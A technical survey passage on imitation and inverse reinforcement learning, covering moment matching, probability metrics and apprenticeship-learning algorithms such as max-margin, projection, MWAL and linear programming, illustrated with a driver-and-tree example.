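Including every $-f$ can penalize a learner for doing better than the expert. The expert hits the tree 10% of the time, so the driver who never hits it does better, but the witness $-x^2$ gives that driver a gap of 0.1 for hitting the tree too rarely. A designer who knows that hitting trees is bad can leave $-x^2$ out of the class so that the learner isn't penalized for this improvement.

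### Why no normalising constant appears

In terms of occupancy measures, the quantity inside the maximum is

$$\sum_{s,a}\big(\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a) - \rho_\pi(s,a)\big)\,f(s,a),$$

which is linear in $f$. For a fixed $f$, both terms are plain averages, so sampled trajectories estimate them without bias. A sample that misses a rare high-return trajectory can therefore still get the average return almost right, even when its estimate of the partition function is far off.

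Deleting the entropy from the maximum-entropy objective leaves $\min_\theta\max_\pi \theta\cdot(\mu(\pi)-\mu_E)$, which is the moment-matching game with its sign reversed and the adversary moving first.

The size of $f$ must be limited because the gap is linear in $f$. Doubling $f$ doubles the gap, so without a limit, any mismatch could produce an arbitrarily large gap. In practice, designers bound a weight vector or a slope, which takes far less computation than summing over all trajectories.

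Statisticians know this construction as an integral probability metric (IPM). Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009), in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification*, define it for two distributions $P$ and $Q$ as

$$\gamma_{\mathcal F}(P,Q) = \sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\big|\mathbb E_P[f] - \mathbb E_Q[f]\big|.$$

An integral probability metric (IPM) compares probability distributions, so applying it to policies requires multiplying each occupancy measure by $1-\gamma$ to make it sum to 1. When $\mathcal F$ contains the negative of each of its functions, the worst-case gap is the IPM between the two scaled measures, divided by $1-\gamma$.

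### What each class measures

For linear rewards $f = w\cdot\phi$, the gap is $w\cdot\Delta$, where $\Delta = \mu_E - \mu(\pi)$ is the vector of feature mismatches. If the weights lie in a 2-norm ball, $\|w\|_2\le 1$, the gap is largest when $w$ points along $\Delta$, and it equals the Euclidean distance $\|\Delta\|_2$. If they lie in a 1-norm ball, $\sum_i|w_i|\le 1$, the gap is largest when all the weight is on the worst-matched feature, and it equals $\max_i|\Delta_i|$. Abbeel and Ng assume that the expert's weights satisfy the 1-norm limit but run their algorithm with the 2-norm limit. This is safe because the 2-norm ball contains the 1-norm ball, so if a learner's moments are within Euclidean distance $\varepsilon$ of the expert's, its return is at most $\varepsilon$ below the expert's.

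A kernel $k(x,y)$ scores how similar two state-action pairs are. It defines a space of functions that behave like linear functions of a feature list, which may be infinitely long. Limiting the norm in that space to 1 gives the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb E[k(X,X')] + \mathbb E[k(Y,Y')] - 2\,\mathbb E[k(X,Y)],$$

where $X, X'$ are independent draws from the expert's distribution and $Y, Y'$ from the learner's. It is large when each distribution resembles itself more than it resembles the other.

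If $f$ ranges over 1-Lipschitz functions, whose values at any two points differ by no more than the distance between them, the result is the Wasserstein distance, the minimum average distance that probability must move to turn the learner's distribution into the expert's. If $f$ can be any function with values between $-1$ and $1$, the result is the total variation distance, $\sum|p-q|$ (many authors halve it). The witness, the function that attains the maximum, is then $+1$ wherever the expert goes more often than the learner and $-1$ wherever the expert goes less often.

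The table applies these classes to two bad drivers. One matches the expert's mean of $x$ but drives straight into the tree 70% of the time, and the other picks each route a third of the time. The kernel is $\exp(-(x-y)^2/2)$.

| Reward class | Worst-case gap | Straight 70% of the time | Each route a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| $wx$ with $\lvert w\rvert\le1$ | difference in the mean of $x$ | 0 | 0.30 |
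| $w_1x+w_2x^2$, 1-norm ball | largest single-feature difference | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| $w_1x+w_2x^2$, 2-norm ball | Euclidean distance between moments | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| kernel space, norm at most 1 | maximum mean discrepancy | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Lipschitz functions | Wasserstein distance | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| all functions from $-1$ to $1$ | total variation | 1.20 | 0.53 |

The rows use different scales, so values can only be compared within a row. With $x$ alone, the driver who usually hits the tree gets a perfect score and the random driver does not. With every other class, the random driver scores better than the driver who usually hits the tree.

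Total variation and Wasserstein distance differ most when positions are continuous. If the expert always passes exactly 1 metre to the left of the tree and the learner passes at 1.01 metres, total variation is 2, its maximum, just as it would be if the learner hit the tree. The Wasserstein distance is 0.01. Wasserstein distance seems the better measure here, but using it means assuming that small changes in position make small changes in reward, which is false at the surface of the tree.

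### Divergences that are not linear

Many imitation methods minimise an f-divergence instead, such as the KL divergence. Sriperumbudur and colleagues call these φ-divergences, after the convex function $\varphi$ in the definition $D_\varphi(P,Q) = \mathbb E_Q[\varphi(p/q)]$. They too are maxima over test functions:

$$D_\varphi(P,Q) = \sup_f\big\{\mathbb E_P[f] - \mathbb E_Q[\varphi^*(f)]\big\},\qquad \varphi^*(u) = \sup_t\{tu-\varphi(t)\}.$$

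Here $f$ may be any function, and the penalty $\varphi^*$ replaces a limit on the function class by discouraging large values. For the KL divergence, $\varphi(t) = t\log t$ and $\varphi^*(u) = e^{u-1}$, so the learner must again estimate an expected exponential. Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove that, apart from trivial cases, total variation is the only distance in both families.

A small KL divergence still guarantees a small imitation gap. Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation by $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, so a KL divergence of 0.02 limits the one-step gap to 0.2 for any reward between $-1$ and $1$. But a large KL divergence does not necessarily mean a large gap. The driver who goes straight 70% of the time never goes right, so the KL divergence of the expert from that driver is infinite, even though every distance in the table is finite.

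### Rewards outside the class

The guarantee holds only if $\mathcal F$ contains the expert's reward. *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (2016) states this assumption explicitly for apprenticeship learning, and *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) notes that the learner may do worse than the expert when the assumption fails. For the driver who goes straight 70% of the time, the objective with $x$ alone is zero, but the true gap is 0.6 if the expert wants to miss the tree.

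If the reward is only slightly outside the class, the loss is small. Write $r^* = w^*\cdot\phi + e$, where $e$ is the part that the features cannot express. The imitation gap is then

$$w^*\cdot\Delta + \sum_{s,a}(\rho_{\pi_E}-\rho_\pi)\,e.$$

Moment matching controls the first term. The second is at most $\|e\|_\infty\sum|\rho_{\pi_E}-\rho_\pi|$, where $\|e\|_\infty$ is the largest value of $|e|$ and the sum cannot exceed $2/(1-\gamma)$. Abbeel and Ng state the result as a loss of order $\|e\|_\infty$. Millard and Baheri (2026), in *Can Optimal Transport Improve Federated Inverse Reinforcement Learning?*, use the same inequality to bound the loss from planning with a slightly wrong reward, and get the same factor.

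With $\gamma = 0.99$ the factor is 200, so an unexpressed reward of 0.01 per step could reduce the return by up to 2, where the maximum return is 100. For the driver, the best approximation to $x^2$ by a constant plus a multiple of $x$ is the constant 0.5, which is off by 0.5 on every route. Including a constant doesn't affect the comparison between policies because it adds the same amount to every policy's return. The one-step bound is then $2\times0.5 = 1$, which is correct but not very useful when the actual gap is 0.6.

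Polynomials are a natural default when the right features are unknown. *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) starts with every state variable and every product of two state variables, including squares. A learner that matches the expectations of all these features also matches the covariance of the states, because $\mathrm{cov}(s) = \mathbb E[ss^\top] - \mathbb E[s]\,\mathbb E[s]^\top$. With $d$ state variables there are $d + d(d+1)/2$ features, or 14 for the four variables of the pole-balancing task CartPole. The method then keeps the features whose totals best predict how probable each demonstration is, and fits their weights by maximum-entropy IRL.

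Baimukashev and colleagues tested this on three simulated control tasks. The last column gives the results for a benchmark policy trained by reinforcement learning on the true reward.

| Task | State variables only | All second-order features | Selected features | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −468 | −221 | −217 | −157 |
| CartPole | 8 | 115 | 455 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −500 | −132 | −135 | −74 |

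State variables alone failed on every task, as $x$ did for the driver. Second-order features helped on all three, but on CartPole the full set still did badly, and only the selected subset came close to the benchmark. Baimukashev and colleagues suggest noise or spurious correlations as the reason. With 200 demonstrations for 14 features, sampling noise seems unlikely to fully explain the result, and the reinforcement learning inside the loop may also have worked poorly.

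Different policies can also match on second-order features. The means of $x$ and $x^2$ determine the policy when there are three routes, but not when positions are continuous. Suppose the expert passes 1 metre to the left or right of the tree with equal probability. A learner that hits the tree 75% of the time and otherwise passes 2 metres to the left or right, equally often, has the same mean of 0 and the same variance of 1. However, the mean of $x^4$ is 1 for the expert and 4 for the learner.

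### Rich classes and reliable estimates

The obvious remedy is a bigger class, but the learner sees only a sample of the expert's behaviour. Let $\hat J_f(\pi_E)$ be the average return of the demonstrations under $f$. Then

$$\max_f\big[J_f(\pi_E)-J_f(\pi)\big] \le \max_f\big[\hat J_f(\pi_E)-J_f(\pi)\big] + \max_f\big|J_f(\pi_E)-\hat J_f(\pi_E)\big|.$$

The learner can reduce only the first term on the right. The second is the worst sampling error over the class, which never shrinks as the class grows, because a rich class contains functions that fit accidents of the sample. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, bound this error using the class's covering number, the number of functions needed to approximate every member to a given accuracy. They also warn that a small class can make two quite different policies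 look close.

Sriperumbudur and colleagues show how much the choice of class affects estimation error for independent samples. The error in estimating MMD shrinks as $m^{-1/2}$ with $m$ samples in any number of dimensions, so halving it takes four times as many samples. For Wasserstein distance in $d > 2$ dimensions, their rate is $m^{-1/d}$, so halving the error in ten dimensions takes 1,024 times as many. For total variation, the obvious estimator may not converge at all. With continuous states, no two samples coincide, so two sets of demonstrations from the same expert appear to be as far apart as possible.

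These rates make MMD look better than it is, because the discrepancy itself can shrink as the dimension grows. Sriperumbudur and colleagues derive a formula for two normal distributions with variance 2 whose means differ by 1 in every coordinate, using a Gaussian kernel of fixed width. The MMD between these distributions is 0.29 in one dimension and 0.02 in ten, even though the means are about three times as far apart in ten dimensions. A learner can therefore have a small MMD and still behave quite differently from the expert, unless the designer adapts the kernel to the problem.

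Chen and colleagues observed a practical version of the trade-off on three simulated control tasks. They compared a neural-network reward with a simpler one that kept the network's first two layers at their random initial values and trained only the last. The full network performed slightly better, but its training was less stable and took longer to converge.

### What expected returns leave out

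Moment matching controls only average returns. Suppose a driver faces the same choice twice and earns 1 each time for taking a shortcut. The expert tosses a coin once and takes either both shortcuts or neither. A learner that tosses a new coin each time visits every state-action pair as often as the expert on average, so their average returns are equal under any reward function of state and action. But the expert always earns a total of 0 or 2, while the learner earns a total of 1 half the time.

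In *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose matching the expert's whole distribution of returns in Wasserstein distance. They argue that this matters in fields such as driving and finance, where human experts often care about risk. Matching the distribution can require a policy with memory. They prove that in some three-step problems, every policy that depends only on the current state and time step produces a return distribution at least 0.5 away from the expert's.

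When the reward is known, a policy that also depends on the reward collected so far can reproduce the expert's return distribution exactly. Lazzati and Metelli tested behavioural cloning with this extra information on 50 random problems with two states, two actions and five steps. With 10,000 demonstrations from experts who used memory, its average error was 0.005, compared with 0.068 for ordinary cloning. For experts without memory, ordinary cloning was slightly more accurate at every sample size. When the reward is unknown, they prove that a polynomial number of demonstrations is enough if the transition probabilities are known, but have no practical algorithm.

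Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do offer an algorithm for unknown rewards. They treat the reward in each state as random and learn its distribution. Where ordinary IRL looks for a reward under which the expert's mean return is at least the learner's, their method asks for first-order stochastic dominance. This means that for every threshold $z$, the expert is no more likely than the learner to earn $z$ or less. If $F_E$ and $F_\pi$ are the cumulative distribution functions of the two returns, the loss adds up the violations:

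$$\int \big[F_E(z) - F_\pi(z)\big]_+\,dz,$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. Integration by parts shows that this equals the largest value of $\mathbb E[u(Z_\pi)] - \mathbb E[u(Z_E)]$ over utility functions $u$ that never decrease and have slope at most 1, where $Z_\pi$ and $Z_E$ are the two returns. It is therefore another worst case over a class of functions, but the functions now apply to the total return instead of to single steps. Ordinary moment matching allows only $u(z) = z$.

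The algorithm alternates between changing the reward to reduce these violations and improving the policy under a risk measure, by default the average of the worst 5% of returns. Wu and colleagues chose a fixed risk measure because they could not optimise the policy against the violations directly.

The clearest evidence for the new loss comes from an experiment on a simulated running robot with a risk-averse expert, which compared the full method with five variants that each lacked one or more of its components. On a scale where the worst variant scores 0 and the best 1, the full method scored 1.00. The variant that replaced the dominance loss with mean matching, but kept the random rewards and the rest of the method, scored 0.22. In a separate test on the same robot, each step taken too fast had a 10% chance of a large penalty. The method learned from ten demonstrations and earned 3,469,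 close to the expert's 3,540, while behavioural cloning earned 2,828.

The learned reward distributions are harder to interpret. In a grid-world test, nine of ten demonstrations went to a goal with a reliable reward rather than one with a variable reward. The method correctly assigned high variance to the variable reward. But a risk-neutral agent that valued the variable goal less could have produced the same demonstrations, so the inference depends on assuming risk aversion. The method also penalizes departures from a prior reward distribution. If every state and action has the prior's reward distribution, the expert's and learner's returns have the same distribution, so neither this penalty nor the dominance loss discourages that solution. Wu and colleagues do not claim that their method recovers a unique reward.

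If only the variance matters, ordinary features can handle it. Let $f(\tau)$ be the feature totals of a trajectory. Under a linear reward with weights $w$, the variance of the return is

$$w^\top\,\mathbb E\big[f(\tau)f(\tau)^\top\big]\,w - (w\cdot\mu)^2.$$

A learner that matches the expected feature totals and the expected products of those totals therefore matches the mean and variance of the return for every $w$. With $k$ features, this adds $k(k+1)/2$ moments, and the policy must track its running totals. In the shortcut example, the expected square of the number of shortcuts is 2 for the expert and 1.5 for the learner, so one extra moment is enough to distinguish them. Wu and colleagues list methods that match a few selected moments of this kind as future work.

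## Algorithms for fixed features

When the reward is a weighted sum of a fixed list of features, the adversary in the moment-matching game chooses only a weight vector. The first algorithms for this case, from 2004 to 2008, solve either a series of ordinary MDPs or a single linear program that represents the whole game. They break ties between equally good policies differently, and in the driver example, the tie-breaking method determines how often the car hits the tree.

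### The max-margin algorithm

Abbeel and Ng assume that the learner can solve the MDP for any reward. Think of each policy as the point $\mu(\pi)$ in a space with one axis per feature. The algorithm collects policies until the expert's point lies close to some weighted average of theirs:

1. Estimate the expert's moments $\mu_E$ from the demonstrations.
2. Pick any policy $\pi_0$ and compute its moments.
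3. Find the weights $w$, with $\|w\|_2\le1$, that maximise the margin $t = \min_j w\cdot(\mu_E - \mu(\pi_j))$, the smallest amount by which the expert beats the policies found so far.
4. If $t\le\varepsilon$, stop.
5. Otherwise solve the MDP for the reward $w\cdot\phi$, add the optimal policy to the collection and go back to step 3.

Step 3 is the problem a support vector machine solves to separate two classes of points by the widest possible gap. Here one class contains only the expert's point and the other contains the learner's points. The limit on the 2-norm makes the problem a quadratic program.

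The margin equals the Euclidean distance from the expert's point to the nearest weighted average of the learner's points. Once the margin falls to $\varepsilon$, some mixture of the policies matches the expert's moments to within $\varepsilon$. A second quadratic program finds the probability of drawing each policy at the start of an episode.

In the driver example with $x$ as the only feature, suppose the algorithm starts with the policy that always goes straight. Its mean is 0 and the expert's is $-0.3$, so the best weight is $-1$ and the margin is 0.3. The optimal policy for the reward $-x$ always goes left and has a mean of $-1$. The expert's mean lies between the two, so the margin drops to zero and the algorithm stops. Going straight 70% of the time and left 30% matches the expert's mean.

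Mixing is essential here. The version of the algorithm in Gammelli and colleagues' 2026 textbook returns the single policy whose moments are closest to the expert's. In this example that policy is "always straight", which hits the tree every time. As an alternative to mixing, Abbeel and Ng let the designer inspect the policies and pick one. When the algorithm stops, at least one of them comes within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's return under the true reward, but which one depends on the reward weights, which only the expert knows. With $k$ features the designer needs to inspect at most $k+1$ policies, because any weighted average of points in $k$ dimensions is also a weighted average of some $k+1$ of them.

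### The projection algorithm

Abbeel and Ng's second algorithm avoids the quadratic program in step 3. It keeps one running mixture with moments $\bar\mu$ and uses the remaining mismatch, $w = \mu_E - \bar\mu$, as the reward weights. If the optimal policy for this reward has moments $\mu'$, the algorithm moves to the point nearest the expert on the line from $\bar\mu$ to $\mu'$:

$$\bar\mu \leftarrow \bar\mu + \lambda(\mu'-\bar\mu),\qquad \lambda = \frac{(\mu'-\bar\mu)\cdot(\mu_E-\bar\mu)}{\|\mu'-\bar\mu\|_2^2}.$$

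The new policy gets probability $\lambda$ in the mixture, and the probabilities of the old ones are multiplied by $1-\lambda$. If the driver's learner starts from "straight", it again gets $\lambda = 0.3$ and stops at 70% straight and 30% left.

Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, showed that this algorithm is an instance of the Frank–Wolfe method from 1956, which minimises a function over a convex set by repeatedly minimising a linear approximation to it. Here the function is $\tfrac12\|\bar\mu-\mu_E\|_2^2$, and minimising its linear approximation over all policies is the same as solving an MDP. Their version also clips $\lambda$ to the range from 0 to 1, because it could leave that range if no policy can produce the moments estimated from a few demonstrations.

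The two algorithms behave differently once there is more than one feature. Suppose the driver's learner matches both $x$ and $x^2$, again starting from "straight". The initial distance to the expert's moments is 0.95. Both algorithms first add "left", which reduces the distance to 0.42, and then add "right". All three routes are now in the collection, so max-margin finds the expert's 60/10/30 split and stops. Projection only reaches a distance of 0.22, with 31% of its probability still on "straight". It can reduce that share only by mixing in other routes, and its next step reduces the distance to 0.18.

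Zahavy and colleagues fix this with "away steps", which remove probability directly from a policy that no longer helps. In the example, an away step at the same point cuts the distance from 0.22 to 0.02. They prove that the error with away steps shrinks by at least a constant factor per iteration, although that factor depends on the geometry of the MDP and may be very close to 1. Away steps also converged faster in their experiments on a five-by-five grid and a driving simulator.

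In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) identify max-margin as another Frank–Wolfe variant that re-optimises all the mixing probabilities at every step. They infer that it should converge faster than projection and write that Abbeel and Ng's 2004 experiments showed this, but Abbeel and Ng reported that projection converged slightly faster.

### Iterations and demonstrations

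For features between 0 and 1, Abbeel and Ng prove that both algorithms stop after at most

$$n = O\!\left(\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\right)$$

iterations. The proof shows that each iteration multiplies the distance by at most $\sqrt{k}/\sqrt{k+(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}$ until it reaches $\varepsilon$. With 64 features and a target of 5% of the maximum return, $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon = 0.05$, this factor is 0.99998. The Frank–Wolfe analysis removes the logarithm.

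The expert's moments also have to be accurate. To finish within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's return with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to have

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

demonstrations. The argument applies Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error of an average of bounded quantities, and requires every one of the $k$ averages to be accurate to $\varepsilon/(2\sqrt k)$. For 64 features, 5% accuracy and 95% confidence, the formula asks for about 400,000 demonstrations, though later analyses need far fewer. Each demonstration can be finite. With $\gamma = 0.99$, cutting it off after about 300 steps changes the return by at most the same 5%.

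### The gridworld and driving experiments

In practice the algorithms needed much less. Abbeel and Ng's first test used a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 regions of 16 by 16, with one feature per region. About a tenth of the regions carried a reward. Each move had a 30% chance of sending the agent in a random direction. With the expert's exact moments, both algorithms approached the expert within the 30 iterations plotted.

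Abbeel and Ng then varied the number of demonstrations from 1 to 100,000 and compared their algorithm with three kinds of direct imitation. The first copied the expert's action in states the expert had visited and acted randomly elsewhere. The other two applied a single rule throughout each region, either choosing actions as often as the expert did there or always taking the expert's most common action. These region-based rules never reached the expert's performance because the best action varies within a region. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, far fewer than copying required, and needed fewer still when it was given the regions that carried rewards.

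The set-up favoured the algorithm in two ways. The algorithm had the exact transition probabilities, which the imitators did not use, and its score was that of the best policy in its collection, which a user could not identify without knowing the true reward.

The second test was a simulated highway on which the learner's car travelled at 25 metres per second, faster than all other traffic. The learner could steer into any of three lanes or drive off the road on either side. Fifteen features recorded the car's lane and the distance to the nearest car in that lane. One researcher demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, or 1,200 time steps per style. The algorithm ran for 30 iterations, and the researchers then chose a policy by inspection. The table gives the expert's moments followed by the learner's. Both can be read as shares of driving time.

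| Style | Collision | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off-road right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.133 / 0.090 | 0.203 / 0.229 | 0.598 / 0.604 | 0.066 / 0.076 |
| Nasty | 0.117 / 0.133 | 0.063 / 0.105 | 0.467 / 0.320 | 0.470 / 0.576 | 0 / 0 |
| Right lane, nice | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0.003 / 0 | 0.706 / 0.745 | 0.291 / 0.255 |
| Right lane, nasty | 0.060 / 0.057 | 0 / 0 | 0.003 / 0 | 0.291 / 0.267 | 0.706 / 0.733 |
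| Middle lane | 0.060 / 0.054 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The learner reproduced the character of all five driving styles, including the nasty driver's habit of hitting other cars. The match was loose in places, though. When imitating the nasty driver, the learner spent 32% of its time in the middle lane, compared with the expert's 47%. This may be partly because the researchers chose a single policy from each collection instead of mixing policies.

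### Doing better than the expert

Matching the moments bounds the difference in return in both directions. The learner does almost as well as the expert, but Syed and Schapire pointed out in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* that it also cannot do much better.

Their remedy is to leave out rewards that the designer knows to be wrong, such as a reward for collisions, just as the driver's designer could leave out $-x^2$. Syed and Schapire define every feature so that more of it is better, and restrict the weights to be non-negative and sum to 1. The learner then solves

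$$v^* = \max_\psi\min_w\; w\cdot\big(\mu(\psi)-\mu_E\big),$$

where $\psi$ is a mixture of policies. This is a zero-sum game in which the adversary looks for the weights under which the learner has the smallest advantage. The value $v^*$ is never negative, because for any fixed weights the optimal policy does at least as well as the expert. It is positive if some mixture beats the expert on every feature at once, and the learner then beats the expert whatever the true weights are.

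Suppose the designer knows that, other things being equal, the driver prefers the left side and wants to miss the tree. The features are then $-x$ and $x^2$, and the expert scores 0.3 and 0.9 on them. A policy that always goes left scores 1 on both, improving on the expert by 0.7 and 0.1. No policy can score above 1 on $x^2$, so the smaller improvement cannot exceed 0.1, and $v^* = 0.1$.

The game has one column for every deterministic policy, far too many to list. Syed and Schapire's algorithm, Multiplicative Weights for Apprenticeship Learning (MWAL), therefore plays it repeatedly. It begins with equal weights on the $k$ features. In each of $T$ rounds it solves the MDP for the current weights, computes the moments of the resulting policy $\pi_t$, and updates

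$$w_i \leftarrow w_i\,\beta^{\,g_i},\qquad g_i = \frac{(1-\gamma)\big(\mu_i(\pi_t)-\mu_{E,i}\big)+2}{4},\qquad \beta = \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{2\ln k/T}},$$

before rescaling the weights to sum to 1. The number $g_i$ lies between 0 and 1 and is largest where the policy beats the expert by most. Since $\beta$ is below 1, weight moves towards the features on which the learner is doing worst. With three features and 100 rounds, $\beta$ is 0.87. At the end the algorithm returns a mixture that gives all $T$ policies equal probability.

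The equal mixture works because of the adversary's regret, the amount by which its average result falls short of what the best fixed weights would have achieved in hindsight. Each $\pi_t$ is optimal for the weights $w_t$, so its advantage over the expert under those weights is at least $v^*$. Averaging over rounds,

$$v^* \le \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T w_t\cdot\big(\mu(\pi_t)-\mu_E\big) \le \min_w w\cdot\big(\mu(\psi)-\mu_E\big) + \text{average regret}.$$

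The mixture's worst-case advantage is therefore at least $v^*$ minus the average regret. For multiplicative weights, that regret is of order $\sqrt{\ln k}/((1-\gamma)\sqrt T)$, so about $\ln k/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2$ rounds are enough to reduce it to about $\varepsilon$.

Going from 10 features to 1,000 multiplies $\ln k$ by 3 and $k\ln k$ by 300. The second grows faster because projection has to shrink a Euclidean distance, which can grow with $\sqrt k$, while MWAL controls only the error in the worst single feature. Constants also matter, so the next table works out the bounds for an accuracy of 5% of the maximum return, with exact MDP solutions and rewards that the features express perfectly. The MWAL column also allows for error in the expert's estimated moments.

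| Features | Projection (2004 proof) | Projection (Frank–Wolfe proof) | MWAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33,000 | 16,000 | 37,000 |
| 64 | 260,000 | 102,000 | 67,000 |
| 1,000 | 5,200,000 | 1,600,000 | 112,000 |

With ten features, projection has the better guarantee, and MWAL's is better only with more features. The guaranteed iteration counts are all far above the 30 iterations of the driving experiment, so they are more useful for judging how the methods scale than how long they take.

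Syed and Schapire tested projection and MWAL on a similar highway with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. A "fast" expert drove at top speed and had 1.1 collisions per second. Projection matched both exactly. MWAL matched the speed but had only 0.5 collisions per second, and it could not avoid the rest without slowing down and so doing worse than the expert on speed. A "bad" expert drove slowly and tried to crash and leave the road, with 2.23 collisions and 8 off-road events per second. Projection copied this behavior too, while MWAL drove at medium speed, had no collisions and never left the road. MWAL drove the same way with no expert, which it handles by setting $\mu_E$ to zero.

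These improvements depend on the signs being right. If the bad expert had wanted to hit cars, as Abbeel and Ng's nasty driver did, MWAL would have failed at the task and projection would have succeeded. Where a sign is uncertain, Syed and Schapire advise including both the feature and its negative. Doing this for every feature forces $v^*$ to zero, so the learner goes back to imitating the expert.

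A designer may also have a rough guess at the whole reward. In *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, Junca and Leiva (2025) add a term to the game that penalises rewards far from this guess. Removing the term gives the ordinary game. They intend the method for experts who are not optimal. It protects the learner less against unlikely rewards, so a bad guess can presumably leave the learner worse off than plain matching would.

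### One linear program

MWAL solves a complete MDP in every round. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, solve the same game in one go by making the occupancy measure itself the unknown:

$$\max_{B,\rho}\; B \quad\text{subject to}\quad B \le \sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\phi_i(s,a) - \mu_{E,i}\;\text{ for every } i,$$
$$\sum_a\rho(s,a) = P_0(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,\rho(s',a'),\qquad \rho(s,a)\ge0.$$

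The second line requires the visits to each state to equal the visits that start there plus the discounted visits that arrive from elsewhere. Any $\rho$ that meets this condition is the occupancy measure of the policy $\pi(a\mid s) = \rho(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\rho(s,a')$. Maximising $B$ maximises the learner's smallest advantage over the expert, so the optimal $B$ equals $v^*$. Abbeel and Ng had suggested a program of this kind as future work.

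The output is a single stationary policy, one whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. Syed and colleagues show how to turn any mixture into such a policy by averaging the occupancy measures of its members and applying the same formula. The conversion preserves every moment, and therefore every expected return, but not the spread of returns. In the earlier shortcut example, it turns the expert's policy into the learner's.

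The linear program was much faster than MWAL in gridworld tests that measured the time to reach 95% of the expert's return. On a 256-by-256 grid with 64 features, it took 589 seconds, compared with 1,470 for the fastest version of MWAL. On a 48-by-48 grid with one feature per cell, it took 11 seconds, compared with 1,128. But the linear program needs the full table of transition probabilities and a variable for every state-action pair, about 262,000 on the larger grid, so it is unsuitable for problems with continuous states.

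It also did worse with imperfect experts. In a driving simulator, Syed and colleagues built three experts, each optimal on one feature and mediocre on the other two. They scored the learners on 10,000 randomly drawn weight vectors.

| Expert | Expert's return | Linear program | MWAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives fast | 8.25 | 8.84 | 9.83 |
| Avoids collisions | 6.32 | 7.26 | 8.76 |
| Stays on the road | 7.49 | 8.12 | 9.74 |

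Syed and colleagues attribute this to poor tie-breaking among policies that are better than the expert's. Their choice of experts makes such ties unavoidable. No policy can beat an expert on the feature for which that expert is optimal, so the best possible $B$ is zero, and any policy at least as good as the expert's on all three features, including the expert's own, solves the program. The driver with features $-x$ and $x^2$ shows how MWAL can choose better among tied policies. Going left 70% of the time and right 30% gives $B = 0.1$, as does always going left, so the linear program may return either. MWAL always goes left, because that is the only optimal policy whenever both weights are positive, and multiplicative updates never reduce a weight to zero.

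### Ties and oscillation

Ties are even more common when the signs are unknown. With $x$ as the driver's only feature, projection started from "straight" returns a policy that hits the tree 70% of the time. Started from "left" or "right", it returns one that goes left 65% of the time and right 35%, and never hits the tree. Both policies match the mean of $x$ perfectly, so they score equally on the objective, and the starting policy determines which one projection returns.

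Alternating best responses doesn't produce a match. An MDP solver returns a policy that goes left for any negative weight on $x$ and right for any positive one. If the current policy goes left, the adversary's best weight is $+1$, which makes the learner go right. The adversary's best weight is then $-1$, which makes the learner go left again, and the cycle repeats forever. Averaged over the cycle, the policies go left half the time and right half the time, so the mean of $x$ is 0 instead of the $-0.3$ needed for a match.

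Suppose instead that the adversary responds to the average of all the policies so far. Starting from "left", the learner has gone left 13 times (65%) and right 7 times (35%) after 20 rounds, so the mean is exactly $-0.3$. The learner still jumps between the two sides after that, but the average stays close to this split. The average avoids the tree only because "straight" is never the unique best response to a reward proportional to $x$, and it would do so even if the driver enjoyed hitting trees.

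Jumping of this kind occurs because every reward has a deterministic optimal policy, but the policy that matches the expert may have to randomise. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* proves that, as a result, for some objectives of this type no fixed reward has the desired behaviour as its only optimum. For the driver, only the uninformative zero weight makes a matching policy optimal. The guarantees for such games therefore cover the average of the policies. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) notes that the latest policy may keep cycling even while the average converges.

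Mixing solves the problem if the learner can store its past policies. This is awkward with neural networks, because averaging the parameters of two networks does not average their behaviour. Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023), in *ReLOAD*, show the problem in constrained reinforcement learning, which has the same game structure. They trained a simulated walker to move while keeping its height below a limit. Training looked stable when averaged over several runs, but within a single run the walker switched between walking normally and lying on the ground.

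An entropy bonus removes the need for mixing. If the learner maximises return plus $\alpha$ times its entropy, it responds to a weight $w$ by choosing each route with probability proportional to $\exp(wx/\alpha)$. A small change in $w$ now makes a small change in the policy, and at $w = -0.466\alpha$ the policy matches the expert's mean. This is the maximum-entropy solution, and with $|w|\le1$ it is the same for every $\alpha$ up to about 2.1. With a larger bonus, matching the mean would require a weight beyond the adversary's limit, so the learner gives up some accuracy for entropy. At $\alpha = 3$ its mean is only $-0.22$.

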